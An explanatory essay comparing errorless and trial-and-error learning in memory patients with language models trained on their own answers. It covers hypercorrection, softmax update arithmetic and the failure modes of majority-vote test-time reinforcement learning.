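In experiments, healthy people often remember a correction better if they were confident in their wrong answer, which psychologists call the *hypercorrection effect*. If errors simply grew stronger with practice, the errors people were most sure of should be the hardest to correct. The effect is weaker in older adults.

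The delta rule explains part of this. A more confident error has a higher b, so the correction is larger. But the confident error also starts out stronger, so one larger correction may not make it weaker than a hesitant error, and something else must help. Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, discuss evidence that people know more about subjects on which they are confidently wrong. After a confident error, they are more likely to get the answer right on a second guess, and when they see the answer they often say they knew it all along. A confident error may mean that the learner already knows much of what they need to correct it.

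Metcalfe and Eich also tested what happens when the correction is false. In five experiments, students at Columbia University answered general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence. A computer then showed them either the right answer or a plausible wrong one to learn. For example, a student asked for the largest US state east of the Mississippi might answer "Minnesota" and then see either "Georgia", which is correct, or "Texas". The students first recalled the word they had seen, then gave what they believed was the true answer.

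Students remembered the new word better after a confident wrong answer than after an unconfident one, whether the new word was true or false. When they had answered correctly, confidence didn't make them more likely to remember a false word, and in one experiment it made them less likely to. Metcalfe and Eich suggest that people respond to the new word by checking it against other things they know. Someone who knows that Georgia lies east of the Mississippi can rule out Texas, but someone who has just answered "Minnesota" may not know enough geography to do so.

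The table shows how often students gave the true answer at the end of two of the experiments. In one, nobody told them whether the word was true. In the other, the computer told them and showed the true answer whenever the word was false.

| First answer | Word to learn | Not told if the word was true | Told, and shown the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 95% | 97% |
| Right | False | 87% | 99% |
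| Wrong | True | 42% | 63% |
| Wrong | False | 3% | 55% |

The 3% is unsurprising, because those students never saw the right answer. The 42% is more revealing, because these students saw it but knew that some of the words might be false, and most still got the question wrong at the end. In the experiments without truth labels, the advantage for confident errors was small or absent by the final test. Corrections seem to work best when learners have good reason to trust them. False corrections did some harm even to students who had started out right, and learners who are already wrong have less knowledge to help them reject a false correction.

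### Children who say "mouses"

In most of these experiments, the learners knew they were supposed to learn the answers. Young children pick up language while doing other things, and Waller and colleagues tested whether corrections still help them. English-speaking children often apply the usual plural rule to exceptions and say "mouses" or "foots". In recorded family conversations, the researchers found 197 such errors by children up to age four. Parents replied with the correct form 50 times and repeated the child's error 32 times. They almost never changed a plural that was already right, so a changed word was a reliable sign of a mistake. Even so, children tried the word again after only seven of the 50 corrections, and in five of those they repeated the error.

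The researchers then ran two experiments in which three- and four-year-olds described pictures to help repair a pretend "dream machine". The children either heard the right plural before speaking or tried to say it first and heard it afterwards. Waller and colleagues call trying first "error-based learning", but it is closer to trial and error, because nobody taught the children to look for their own mistakes.

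In the first experiment, with 56 children, the game was mainly about counting. Children who heard the right plural first cut their error rate from 68% to 48%. Those who tried first went from 69% to 64%, a change that could be due to chance. The second experiment, with 99 children, removed the counting so that the names of the objects mattered more. The error rate fell from 81% to 55% for words the children heard first and from 85% to 61% for words they tried first, so the two methods worked about equally well. Children may need a reason to pay attention to the word before a correction can help them.

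These results don't show which method works better in the long run, because the children took the final test at the end of a 15-minute game and retrieval practice shows its advantage mainly after a delay. In earlier studies, Saxton and colleagues taught children the past tenses of invented verbs, such as "pold" for "pell", and found that trying first worked better. Waller and colleagues suggest that the children in those studies had never practised saying "pelled", whereas many children have said "mouses" often enough to make it a habit.

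Adults can also learn their own slips. Waller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who mixed up sounds, saying "beg pet" for "peg bet", were four times more likely to make the same slip later. Some of those phrases may have been harder for them, but the finding fits the view that saying something wrong makes it easier to say again. A confident wrong answer to a quiz question isn't necessarily a habit, because someone may be certain of it but have rarely said it. Such an error could be easier to correct than one they have repeated for years.

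### Feedback, severity and transfer

The evidence for errorless learning conflicts less with the evidence for learning from mistakes if what matters is whether a correction takes effect. Baddeley and Wilson's amnesic participants were always told the right word in the end, but their wrong guesses still interfered later. The children who tried first in the counting game also heard the right plurals afterwards, but they hardly improved. Good feedback therefore isn't enough if the learner can't remember it or doesn't pay attention to it.

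This also helps to explain why the severity of a patient's memory loss matters. In a review that Voigt-Radloff and colleagues summarise, Clare and Jones argued that errorless learning may be most useful for people with severe memory loss, and found mixed results in early and moderate dementia. *Functional network activity during errorless and trial‐and‐error color‐name association learning* cites reports that trial and error has longer-lasting effects than errorless learning in young adults and people with early-stage dementia. In the clinical evidence, amnesic patients did much better without errors, while people with aphasia often gained more from trying to recall words. These two large differences may be compatible, because aphasia impairs language, and someone who has it may still remember a correction well.

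The two rehabilitation trials don't settle whether the most impaired patients need errorless teaching outside the laboratory. REDALI-DEM included only people with mild to moderate dementia. In the cooking trial, "severe" described the original brain injury, not the person's memory, and the researchers excluded people whose cognitive problems would have prevented them from taking part. A similar trial of everyday tasks in people with severe amnesia would test this better.

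Error-based learning has better evidence of transfer than errorless learning, but only to similar tasks. It helped people apply what they learned from cooking a stir-fry to making a cake and an omelette, but neither method in REDALI-DEM improved patients' daily functioning beyond the tasks they had practised. Retrieval practice in healthy people can likewise help with related questions, but rarely, if ever, with unrelated subjects. Ownsworth and colleagues therefore suggest errorless learning for fixed routines, such as setting an alarm on a phone, and error-based learning for tasks that vary.

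## How far the comparison between patients and language models holds

A language model that trains on its own answers is in some ways like a patient who learns by guessing. The analogy pairs things that play similar roles, but it doesn't show that brains and language models learn in the same way.

Nobody seems to have compared errorless learning with self-training in print, though some authors have come close. McClelland comes closest in *How Far Can You Go with Hebbian Learning*, asking how people learn from their own responses and using small neural networks to explain why they sometimes fail. The paper also describes an experiment with VC, a severely amnesic man who heard improbable sentences such as "medicine cures hiccups". VC later gave the right ending for 45% of the sentences he had only listened to, 15% of those he had first completed himself, and 5% of those he had never heard.

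Others have compared language models with amnesic patients, but for different reasons. *Nested Learning* (2025) and *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) liken a model to someone who keeps old memories but can't form new ones, because the model loses what it reads in a conversation when the conversation ends. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) compares models to patients with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder, and notes that a model's self-corrections don't last. All three papers describe models in use, whose parameters stay fixed. Self-training changes the parameters, so an error can have a lasting effect.

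*Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* (2025) uses a neural network to study a disease that erodes knowledge of words and objects. The network made errors in the order typical of patients only if it kept learning after it was damaged.

### Matching the parts

| Rehabilitation | Language models |
|---|---|
| Guessing without feedback | Self-training without a verifier |
| Explicit memory, which rules out rejected guesses | A verifier |
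| Source memory | Records of which text the model wrote |
| Preventing errors | Training on vetted demonstrations, meaning solutions that someone has already checked |

A model that self-trains without a verifier is most like the Japanese learners who practised a hard pair of sounds without being told whether their answers were right. Baddeley and Wilson's amnesic patients always eventually heard the right word, so they are more like a model that trains on both QUILL and QUOTE, with nothing in the text to mark which is right.

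In the clinic, the experimenter judges each guess and the patient has to remember the judgement. In training, a verifier does both jobs, because the parameters change as soon as it judges a guess, so the model doesn't need to remember the result. But a verifier can only accept or reject what the model has already produced. McClelland suggests that healthy learners often use explicit memory to recall the right answer from an earlier round, and practise that instead of guessing again.

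Models can have trouble with source memory too. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) had six open models complete pairs of words, either by copying a word from the prompt or by making one up, and then identify where each word had come from. When the question came immediately, the models always recognised their own words. When it came after a whole block of pairs, they were right about 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own, an average of 57% compared with 50% for guessing. Feedback on each answer removed the difference between the two kinds of word but left the average at 57%. Page and colleagues' patients made a similar mistake when they took their own wrong guesses for the experimenter's words. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

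Developers can keep records instead of relying on the model. Translation researchers, for example, have tagged machine-translated training sentences to distinguish them from human translations (*Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, 2019). Web text usually has no such label, but a detector can estimate whether a machine wrote it. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos used a detector to give likely human text more weight in training, which prevented collapse when there was enough human text.

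Rewriting can hide which model wrote a text. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven models had written a passage, and it was right 98.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 29% after another model rewrote the passages in the style of company filings. A separate detector could still distinguish machine text from human text almost perfectly, though the study included only one collection of human text.

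Even a perfect record of who wrote a text doesn't show whether the text is good to train on. Armstrong had a model write 160 passages, trained it on half of them and repeated the process for three rounds. One rule for choosing the half kept the passages that a classifier found hardest to attribute to a known source, and another kept those that a second model found most predictable. Under either rule, the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, rose by about 7.5 points per round on human writing. Choosing passages at random gave almost the same result, though the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of about one point per round. It also didn't test whether separating human from machine text helps, because the model had written all the passages.

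Knowing where an answer came from helps a patient identify errors more than it helps a developer. A patient who remembers guessing QUILL can infer that it was wrong, because the experimenter supplied only right answers. A model's own answer may well be correct, so a developer who knows that the model wrote it can infer much less about its accuracy.

A model trained on vetted demonstrations never attempts the answer itself, which is the weakness Middleton and Schwartz identified in errorless learning. It also gets little practice at noticing its own mistakes, as in the cooking trial, where noticing mistakes was the therapist's job during errorless learning.

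*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a related problem in models, which often fail to correct an error in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. Fine-tuning on examples of errors followed by corrections reduced this blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of the examples did not involve mathematics, yet the models became better at correcting mathematical errors, which is broader transfer than the cooking trial found in patients.

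### One question with three answers

Suppose a model answers a question in three ways. It gives A, which is wrong, with probability 0.5, B, which is right, with probability 0.3, and C, which is also wrong, with probability 0.2. Each answer has a score s, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(A) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B) + e^s(C))

Training on an answer raises its score by one minus its probability and lowers each other answer's score by that other answer's probability. (The software multiplies these changes by a small learning rate, so the actual changes are much smaller.) Suppose answers A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the model samples A and trains on it, A's score changes by +0.5, B's by −0.3 and C's by −0.2. If it samples B and trains on it, the changes are −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2.

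A comes up more often than B but gains less each time. Multiplying each set of changes by the chance of sampling that answer shows how much it contributes to the average:

| Answer sampled | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong, most common) | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| B (right) | −0.15 | +0.21 | −0.06 |
| C (wrong) | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.16 |
| All samples together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

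Training on every sample therefore has no average effect on the scores, even though 70% of the samples are wrong.

The same is true of any model, however complicated. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, gives a short proof. The probabilities of all possible answers x always add up to one. If a change to the parameters makes some answers more probable, it must make others less probable by the same total amount. In symbols, where ∇ is the gradient, which shows how a quantity responds to each parameter:

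Σ ∇p(x) = 0

Training on an answer follows the gradient of the logarithm of its probability. By a standard rule of calculus, ∇p(x) equals p(x) × ∇log p(x), so:

Σ p(x) × ∇log p(x) = 0

The left side is the average training step when the model samples each answer with probability p(x) and trains on all of them, so the average step is zero.

A reward changes this by giving some samples more weight than others. If r is the reward for an answer and r̄ is the average reward over all samples, the average push on that answer's score is:

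push = p × (r − r̄)

When every answer earns a reward of 1, r equals r̄ and the push is zero. When only A, the most common answer, earns it, r̄ is 0.5 and the pushes are +0.25 for A, −0.15 for B and −0.10 for C (first row of the table). When a verifier rewards only B, the right answer, r̄ is 0.3 and the pushes are −0.15 for A, +0.21 for B and −0.06 for C (second row). The model produces the same answers in all three cases, so whether training entrenches A or corrects it depends on which answers earn the reward.

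McClelland considers a similar change to Hebb's rule:

Δw = ε × R × a × b

Here R is a reward signal, which rises when the learner is told that a response was right and falls, perhaps below zero, when told it was wrong. R has to stay positive when there is no feedback, because some of the Japanese learners improved without any. A constant positive R strengthens whatever response the learner makes, but in a language model a constant reward cancels out. So the simplest warning from the clinic, that practising an error strengthens it, doesn't apply to a model that trains on all its answers in the proportions it gives them.

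Even if training changes a model's probabilities by zero on average, random sampling can still shift them. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, a model that repeatedly samples answers and trains on all of them loses *entropy* on average, meaning its probabilities become less evenly spread. Suppose two answers each start at 50%. If one happens to come up more often in a small sample, the split might become 60–40 in its favour, which is less even than before, whichever answer it is. Over many steps, the model can lose variety without any consistent push towards a particular answer.

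Drayson and colleagues provide a rough test of the arithmetic. They trained models for nine generations, each on the previous generation's output. When the software sampled tokens according to their probabilities, SmolLM2's perplexity on human text rose only from 13.4 to 14.8. When it always chose the most probable token, which distorts the proportions, perplexity rose to 90.2. But the perplexity of GPT-2, an older model, rose from 29.3 to 58.6 even with ordinary sampling. The proof doesn't quite cover this experiment, because each generation started again from the original model, but the GPT-2 result still shows that sampling in the right proportions doesn't guarantee stability.

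### Correcting confident errors

People often learn more from a correction when they were confident in their wrong answer. To see whether the same could be true of a model, suppose it answers A with probability 0.9, C with probability 0.09, and B, the right answer, with probability 0.01.

A right-or-wrong reward pushes B's score up by an average of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. If the developers instead supply B as the training target, the push is 0.99, a hundred times larger. The difference arises because the model samples B only once in a hundred tries. When it does, the reward also produces a push of 0.99.

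Some reinforcement learning methods compensate for this by giving rare successes more weight. GRPO divides the push by the standard deviation of the rewards. MaxRL, which Huang and colleagues also analyse, aims to increase the logarithm of the success rate, and so in effect divides the push by that rate. The table shows the average push on B's score, assuming the model produces enough samples to include some right answers.

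| Training method | B starts at 30% | B starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.21 | 0.0099 |
| Reward with GRPO's scaling | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Reward with MaxRL's scaling | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Supplying the right answer | 0.70 | 0.99 |

In practice, the samples may include no right answers to give more weight to. Ten samples would miss B about 90% of the time, and no scaling can help when they do. Confident errors are therefore slow to correct with an ordinary reward but quick to correct when the model is given the answer.

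This matches part of what psychologists find in people, who learn much more from seeing the answer than from being told only whether they were right. Fraundorf and colleagues note that feedback also helps people retain a right answer they weren't sure of. Similarly, when a model is rewarded for a right answer it sampled, the update is larger if the answer was improbable.

The hypercorrection effect doesn't carry over to language models. When developers supply the right answer, a confident error produces a larger update, but the right answer's probability also has to rise further. If there are only two possible answers, raising the right one from 1% to 50% this way takes about four times as much training as raising it from 30% to 50%. With an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, it takes about 30 times as much. Confident errors are therefore harder to correct with either method, whereas in people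 they are often easier. Metcalfe and Eich explained this by suggesting that people tend to know more about subjects on which they are confidently wrong, but this arithmetic doesn't account for such knowledge.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A patient can make only a few guesses before becoming tired or upset, but developers can sample a model thousands of times on one question. In 1,000 samples, an answer with a probability of 1% should appear about ten times, so a verifier can find correct answers that the model rarely gives. Repeated sampling can also do more damage if the selection rule is bad, because it gives training more chances to reinforce the same error.

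Developers can also undo training by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model's parameters, while nobody can restore a patient's memory to its state before a wrong guess. But someone has to notice first that the model has gotten worse, and restoring it doesn't remove any of its wrong answers that were already published on the web. Because parameters can be copied, developers can train identical models in different ways and compare the results, which no clinical trial can do with patients.

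A language model has no counterpart to the human brain's separate fast and slow memory systems. The text of a conversation works a little like the fast system, because the model can use a correction it has just read, but ordinary training changes the parameters without using earlier conversations. Self-distillation comes closer to the human arrangement when the teacher has the right answer in its prompt and training transfers the teacher's resulting behavior into the parameters.

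Finally, a model can learn from being told only that an answer is wrong. In the first example, a penalty for A lowers its score by an average of 0.25 and raises B's by 0.15 and C's by 0.10, even though the model is never told that B is right. A verifier that penalises every wrong answer has the same average effect as one that rewards every right answer, because adding the same amount to all the rewards doesn't change the average update.

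The benefit is smaller for a confident error. When A has a probability of 0.9, penalising A alone raises the score of the other wrong answer, C, by 0.081 and that of the correct answer, B, by only 0.009. Training may therefore replace one error with another.

### What the comparison predicts

A learner that follows Hebb's rule and trains on its own answers without selection should give a common wrong answer more and more often. The arithmetic of language models implies no such trend on average, though their answers may become less varied. Developers could test this by training many copies of a model on separate random samples of its own answers. If a wrong answer starts at 50%, its frequency should rise in some copies and fall in others, and the average should stay close to 50% as long as the training steps are small.

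Rewarding the most common answer should reinforce it whether it is right or wrong. Training with a reliable verifier should correct errors on questions the model already gets right fairly often, but have little effect where right answers are very rare. On those questions, supplying the answer or a strong hint should work much better. If ordinary rewards corrected confident errors as quickly as hesitant ones, the three-answer example would be a poor guide to real models, perhaps because training on other questions matters more.

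The clinical evidence also suggests that models trained only on flawless solutions will do well on familiar questions but recover poorly from their own mistakes. Training on examples of errors followed by corrections should help them recover. Wrong guesses did the most harm to patients who couldn't remember being corrected, so keeping errors out of the training text should matter most when the verifier is unreliable or there isn't one.

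## Whether agreement among a model's own answers can correct it

When a language model answers the same question many times, its most common answer is usually more accurate than a single answer. *Test-time reinforcement learning* turns this into a training method by using the most common answer in place of an answer key. Developers can then train a model on questions they have no answers to, including those on the test it is about to take.

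### Training on a vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *TTRL*. For each question, a round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers the question 64 times.
2. The software extracts the final answers and uses the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. Of the 64 responses, 32 go into training. Each gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
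4. GRPO makes the rewarded responses more probable and the others less so. The next time the question comes up, the updated model votes again.

The table shows the percentage of questions that four models answered correctly in one try, before and after this training. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics contests, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

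| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The mathematics gains are large for a method that uses no answer key, but some of them probably come from abilities that ordinary fine-tuning would also bring out. Before being fine-tuned to follow instructions, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 60.5% to 80.5% on MATH-500. The fine-tuned version started at 74.0% and reached 79.5% (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*).

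A model that learned only to repeat its original majority answers could not become more accurate than those answers. Zuo and colleagues found that models could exceed this limit. When they trained a small model on AMC, its majority answers became more accurate along with its single answers, so some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right.

The danger of training on guesses was well known before language models. Researchers used to train image classifiers on a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones, using the classifier's best guesses as labels for the rest. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), Arazo, Ortego and colleagues showed that a classifier trained this way can fit its own wrong guesses, a problem known as *confirmation bias*. They reduced it partly by including some correctly labelled examples in every training batch,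 but test-time reinforcement learning has no such examples.

### Two ways for a vote to go wrong

Wang and colleagues separate two causes of a wrong vote. The model's favourite answer, the one it would give most often over unlimited samples, may be wrong. Or the favourite may be right but lose the vote by chance, because the model gave only a limited number of answers. For a question with two possible answers, they write the chance of a wrong vote as:

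U = B + (1 − 2B) × V

B is 1 if the model's favourite answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and V is the chance that the vote picks a different answer. If the favourite is right, the chance of a wrong vote, U, equals V, and taking more samples reduces it. If the favourite is wrong, U equals 1 − V, and the vote can produce the right label only if the samples happen to favour another answer.

They also give an upper limit for V, where m is the number of samples and ρ is the chance that one answer is right:

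V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4. With 65 samples, the limit on V is exp(−1.3), or 0.27, so the vote is wrong at least 73% of the time. With 257 samples, it is wrong at least 99% of the time. The exact figures are higher still:

| Samples in the vote | Wrong votes if the right answer has a 40% chance | Wrong votes if it has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
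| 65 | about 95% | about 5% |
| 257 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Voting among a model's own answers makes the model more reliable if it is usually right and less reliable if it is usually wrong. Developers can see how strongly the answers agree, but they need outside information to tell whether the model is usually right.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without half the votes, as long as it gets more than any other answer. If it has a probability of 40% and six wrong answers have 10% each, a vote of 65 samples picks it more than 99.9% of the time. In the 17 × 24 example, though, 40% wasn't enough, because one slip produced 398 half the time. Voting works best when a model's mistakes differ from one another, as careless slips often do, and fails when a misconception or shortcut keeps leading to the same wrong answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time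 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies such repeated errors as a particular risk in complex reasoning. They may also be one reason for the small gains on GPQA, where there are only a few answer options and wrong answers are therefore more likely to coincide.

The number of samples matters more when the leading answers are close in probability. If the right answer has a probability of 20% and a wrong answer has 16%, the wrong answer will be at least as common as the right one about a third of the time with 64 samples, but only about 2% of the time with 1,000.

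Wang and colleagues found that training progressed more steadily with 64 samples per question than with 16. But when Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, increased the number from 8 to 64 in a related method, average accuracy barely changed (34.4% both times), although each step took five times as long. Questions where the model's most common answer is wrong would explain this, since extra samples can't correct that answer.

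### How a wrong answer locks in

Training on a wrong vote makes the same wrong vote more likely next time. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, with a strength β. If each round fully optimises the vote reward against a penalty for moving away from the previous round's model, it multiplies the winner's odds by e^(1/β). With β equal to 1, the odds grow about 2.7 times per round. The answers to 17 × 24 would change like this:

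| Round | 398 (wrong) | 408 (right) | 418 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Real training moves in much smaller steps, but in the same direction for as long as 398 keeps winning.

When the majority answer is rewarded, GRPO penalizes a correct answer especially heavily once it has become rare. If seven of eight samples give the wrong answer, 398, and one gives the correct answer, 408, each wrong answer scores +0.38 and the correct one scores −2.65. Once all eight give 398, every score is zero and the model learns nothing more from the question. Ye and colleagues call this an absorbing state because training on the vote alone can't change it. Updates from other questions could still change the answer.

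Lin and colleagues observed this process in Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500. Among problems the model ended up getting wrong or doing much worse on, the right answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none in the final third. They call the early period, when the right answer can still win, the *correct-answer extinction window*. Once the model got much worse at a problem, it rarely recovered.

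They also found a warning sign that can be measured without an answer key. The *flip rate* is the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one training step to the next. It is high while answers compete and falls once one takes over. In the Llama run, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it fell. But the flip rate also falls when the right answer takes over, so a fall doesn't show whether the winning answer is right. Using the flip rate mainly to weaken or skip risky updates raised Llama's average accuracy on four tests from 24.1% to 29.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 42.3% to 45.5%.

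An error can also spread from one question to nearly all of them. Ye and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on its own majority votes on 7,500 mathematics problems. Making the answer "1" more probable on some questions also made it more probable on others, where it then won more votes. By the end, the model answered "1" to almost everything. Its average reward had risen from 1.354 to 1.996, apparently out of 2, with one point for agreement and one for a readable answer. Its accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1.

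The model could still reason after its answers had gone wrong. In one example from voting-based training, a model correctly calculated that two numbers added up to −5/3, then gave 1 as its final answer. Ye and colleagues therefore kept training from directly changing the probabilities of the final answer's tokens, while still rewarding the reasoning that led to it. Together with a softer reward, this prevented the collapse. Across nine tests, the small model averaged 35.2%, compared with 35.6% when trained with an answer key and 32.6% with ordinary voting. Voting had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers used the best saved version of the voting-trained model, which they picked with a labelled validation set that a developer without any answers wouldn't have.

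### How many problems get worse

Among the problems that Lin and colleagues tracked, degraded ones outnumbered learned ones by 31 to 1. The models already solved another 44.5% reliably at the start, so the researchers conclude that voting mostly reinforces what a model can already do. The results for each model on MATH-500 vary widely:

| Model | Degraded | Learned | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
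| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

The categories leave out much of Qwen3-4B's improvement. The model gained 36 points but "learned" only 0.4% of the problems, so most of the gain must have come on problems it already solved sometimes, which don't count as learned. Each problem's starting figure is also an average over the first three checkpoints (saved versions of the model), so it may already include some early gains.

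The "degraded" category is also broad. It includes a problem whose accuracy falls from 90% to 65%, even though the model still usually gets it right and the paper's definitions also count it as "stable always right". Average accuracy could still rise despite such drops if other problems improved more. But drops of this size can't resolve the inconsistency in the Llama figures, where the reported losses are much larger.

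Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same test and found much less damage. Ordinary voting raised its accuracy from 40.3% to 57.4%. The model still solved about 90% of the problems that its first majority votes had got right, and it also solved some new ones. Voting does make the model fail some problems it had previously got right, but the ratio of 31 to 1 is a poor guide to how many.

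Stronger models often gain a lot with little damage, as Qwen3-4B did. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already had extensive training in reasoning, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME in experiments by Zuo and colleagues. When a model's most common answer is already correct on more questions, the vote reinforces fewer errors.

A model that starts out accurate can still end up less accurate after long training. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on majority votes for ten passes through the data. Its accuracy on a validation set rose from 76.3% to 79.8%, then fell to 75.1%. All these models have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest current systems.

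### Rewarding certainty

Some methods skip the vote and reward the model for confident answers. He et al. list several measures of confidence. One is the probability the model gives to its whole response. Another is the average entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is low when one token has most of the probability at each step. A third compares those probabilities with a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. Using any of these measures as a reward assumes that a confident answer is more likely to be right.

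The effect resembles a vote. In the earlier example with three answers at 50%, 30% and 20%, suppose the reward is the logarithm of the answer's probability. The average pushes on their scores are then +0.17, −0.05 and −0.12. The most probable answer becomes more probable and the others become less probable, whether or not the top answer is right.

In practice, certainty has been the less stable of the two rewards. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary voting with RENT, a method that rewards low entropy, using five models and six tests. They reported accuracy at the end of a fixed training period. Compared with the untrained models, the 30 results for each method divide as follows:

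| Result at the end of training | Voting | Certainty (RENT) |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate than before | 23 | 7 |
| Less accurate than before | 4 | 12 |
| Training collapsed | 3 | 11 |

Two of the tests have only 30 questions, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the overall difference is large. It is much smaller when researchers pick the best checkpoint. In Ye and colleagues' comparison of best checkpoints, one of three models did slightly better with rewards for low entropy than with voting, another did slightly worse, and the third did clearly worse. Rewards for certainty can help early in training, but developers without an answer key may not know when to stop training.

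One reason for the instability is that a model can become certain without answering the question. When Ye and colleagues rewarded low entropy on a writing task, the model learned to respond to nearly every prompt with three dots instead of an answer. Repeated dots are easy to predict. A vote at least requires separate samples to reach the same final answer, although a model can also do that without answering the question, as in the run that ended in "1".

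### Errors outvoted by related examples

If a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, a majority vote among its answers to that question can't correct it, but its answers to similar questions might. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved a result of this kind for classifiers in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. In their setup, a new classifier learns from another classifier's pseudo-labels and must also give similar examples the same label. Two photographs of a dog might count as similar if small changes, such as cropping or rotating, could make them nearly match.

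The proof depends on an *expansion assumption*. Take any group of wrongly labelled examples in a class, and add all their neighbours in that class. The enlarged group must be at least c times as big as the original, unless it already fills the class. When c is large, the mistakes as a whole have many correctly labelled neighbours. If c is greater than 3 and fewer than a third of the labels in each class are wrong, the new classifier's error satisfies:

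new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × old error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Here μ measures how often the true label changes between an example and a slightly altered copy of it. If c is 5, μ is close to zero and 20% of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, then the new error is at most about 10%. The classifier can't fit the wrong labels without treating similar examples differently, so the correct labels on similar examples outweigh the wrong ones.

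The theorem shows that training on wrong labels needn't entrench them, but it doesn't directly cover test-time reinforcement learning. It assumes fixed pseudo-labels and a classifier that fits them as well as possible while staying consistent across neighbouring inputs. Language models generate answers rather than classify inputs, and it is less clear what counts as a neighbour of a mathematics problem.

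A method called Co-Reward rewords each question and uses the model's majority answer to each version to reward its answers to the other. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it beat ordinary voting in only two of 30 cases. Ye and colleagues found it better on one of three models and slightly worse on the other two. A model that misunderstands a question will often misunderstand the reworded version too, in which case both majority answers are wrong and neither can correct the other.

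Training on other problems may do more to correct a wrong majority vote. In the runs where Wang and colleagues tracked individual problems, models learned to solve some whose first majority vote had been wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning a model learns on one problem carries over to related ones. This would also explain how the models trained by Zuo and colleagues became more accurate than their original votes. Whether the carryover helps or hurts depends on the mix of right and wrong votes, because a method learned from mostly right votes can correct a wrong one on another problem, but a bad habit can spread in the same way.

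### Leaving out weak votes

Developers can also decline to reward any answer when the vote is too close or too scattered. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) accept the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the original answers to 17 × 24, 398 leads 408 by only 10 points, 50% to 40%, so the method wouldn't reward it. If 398 had 60% and 408 had 30%, the method would accept 398, even though it is wrong.

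Weak votes matter more under GRPO because of how it scales rewards. If a fraction f of the responses match the winning answer, each of them scores:

√((1 − f)/f)

A response that agrees with 90% of the others scores 0.33, while one that agrees with only 10% scores 3. The total push toward the winning answer also depends on how many responses share it. That push is 0.3 when the answer has 10% of the votes and 0.5 when it has half. Without GRPO's scaling, the pushes would be 0.09 and 0.25, so the scaling increases the influence of a winning answer with few votes relative to one with half.

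Yan and colleagues tested their rule by removing it from their full method, which also penalises some rare answers. For Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025, accuracy was 8.4% with the rule and 3.9% without it. On AMC, which is easier, it was 41.5% with the rule and 41.8% without. These results are consistent with weak votes being mostly wrong on hard questions and often right on easier ones. But AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the gain there is little more than one extra question solved.

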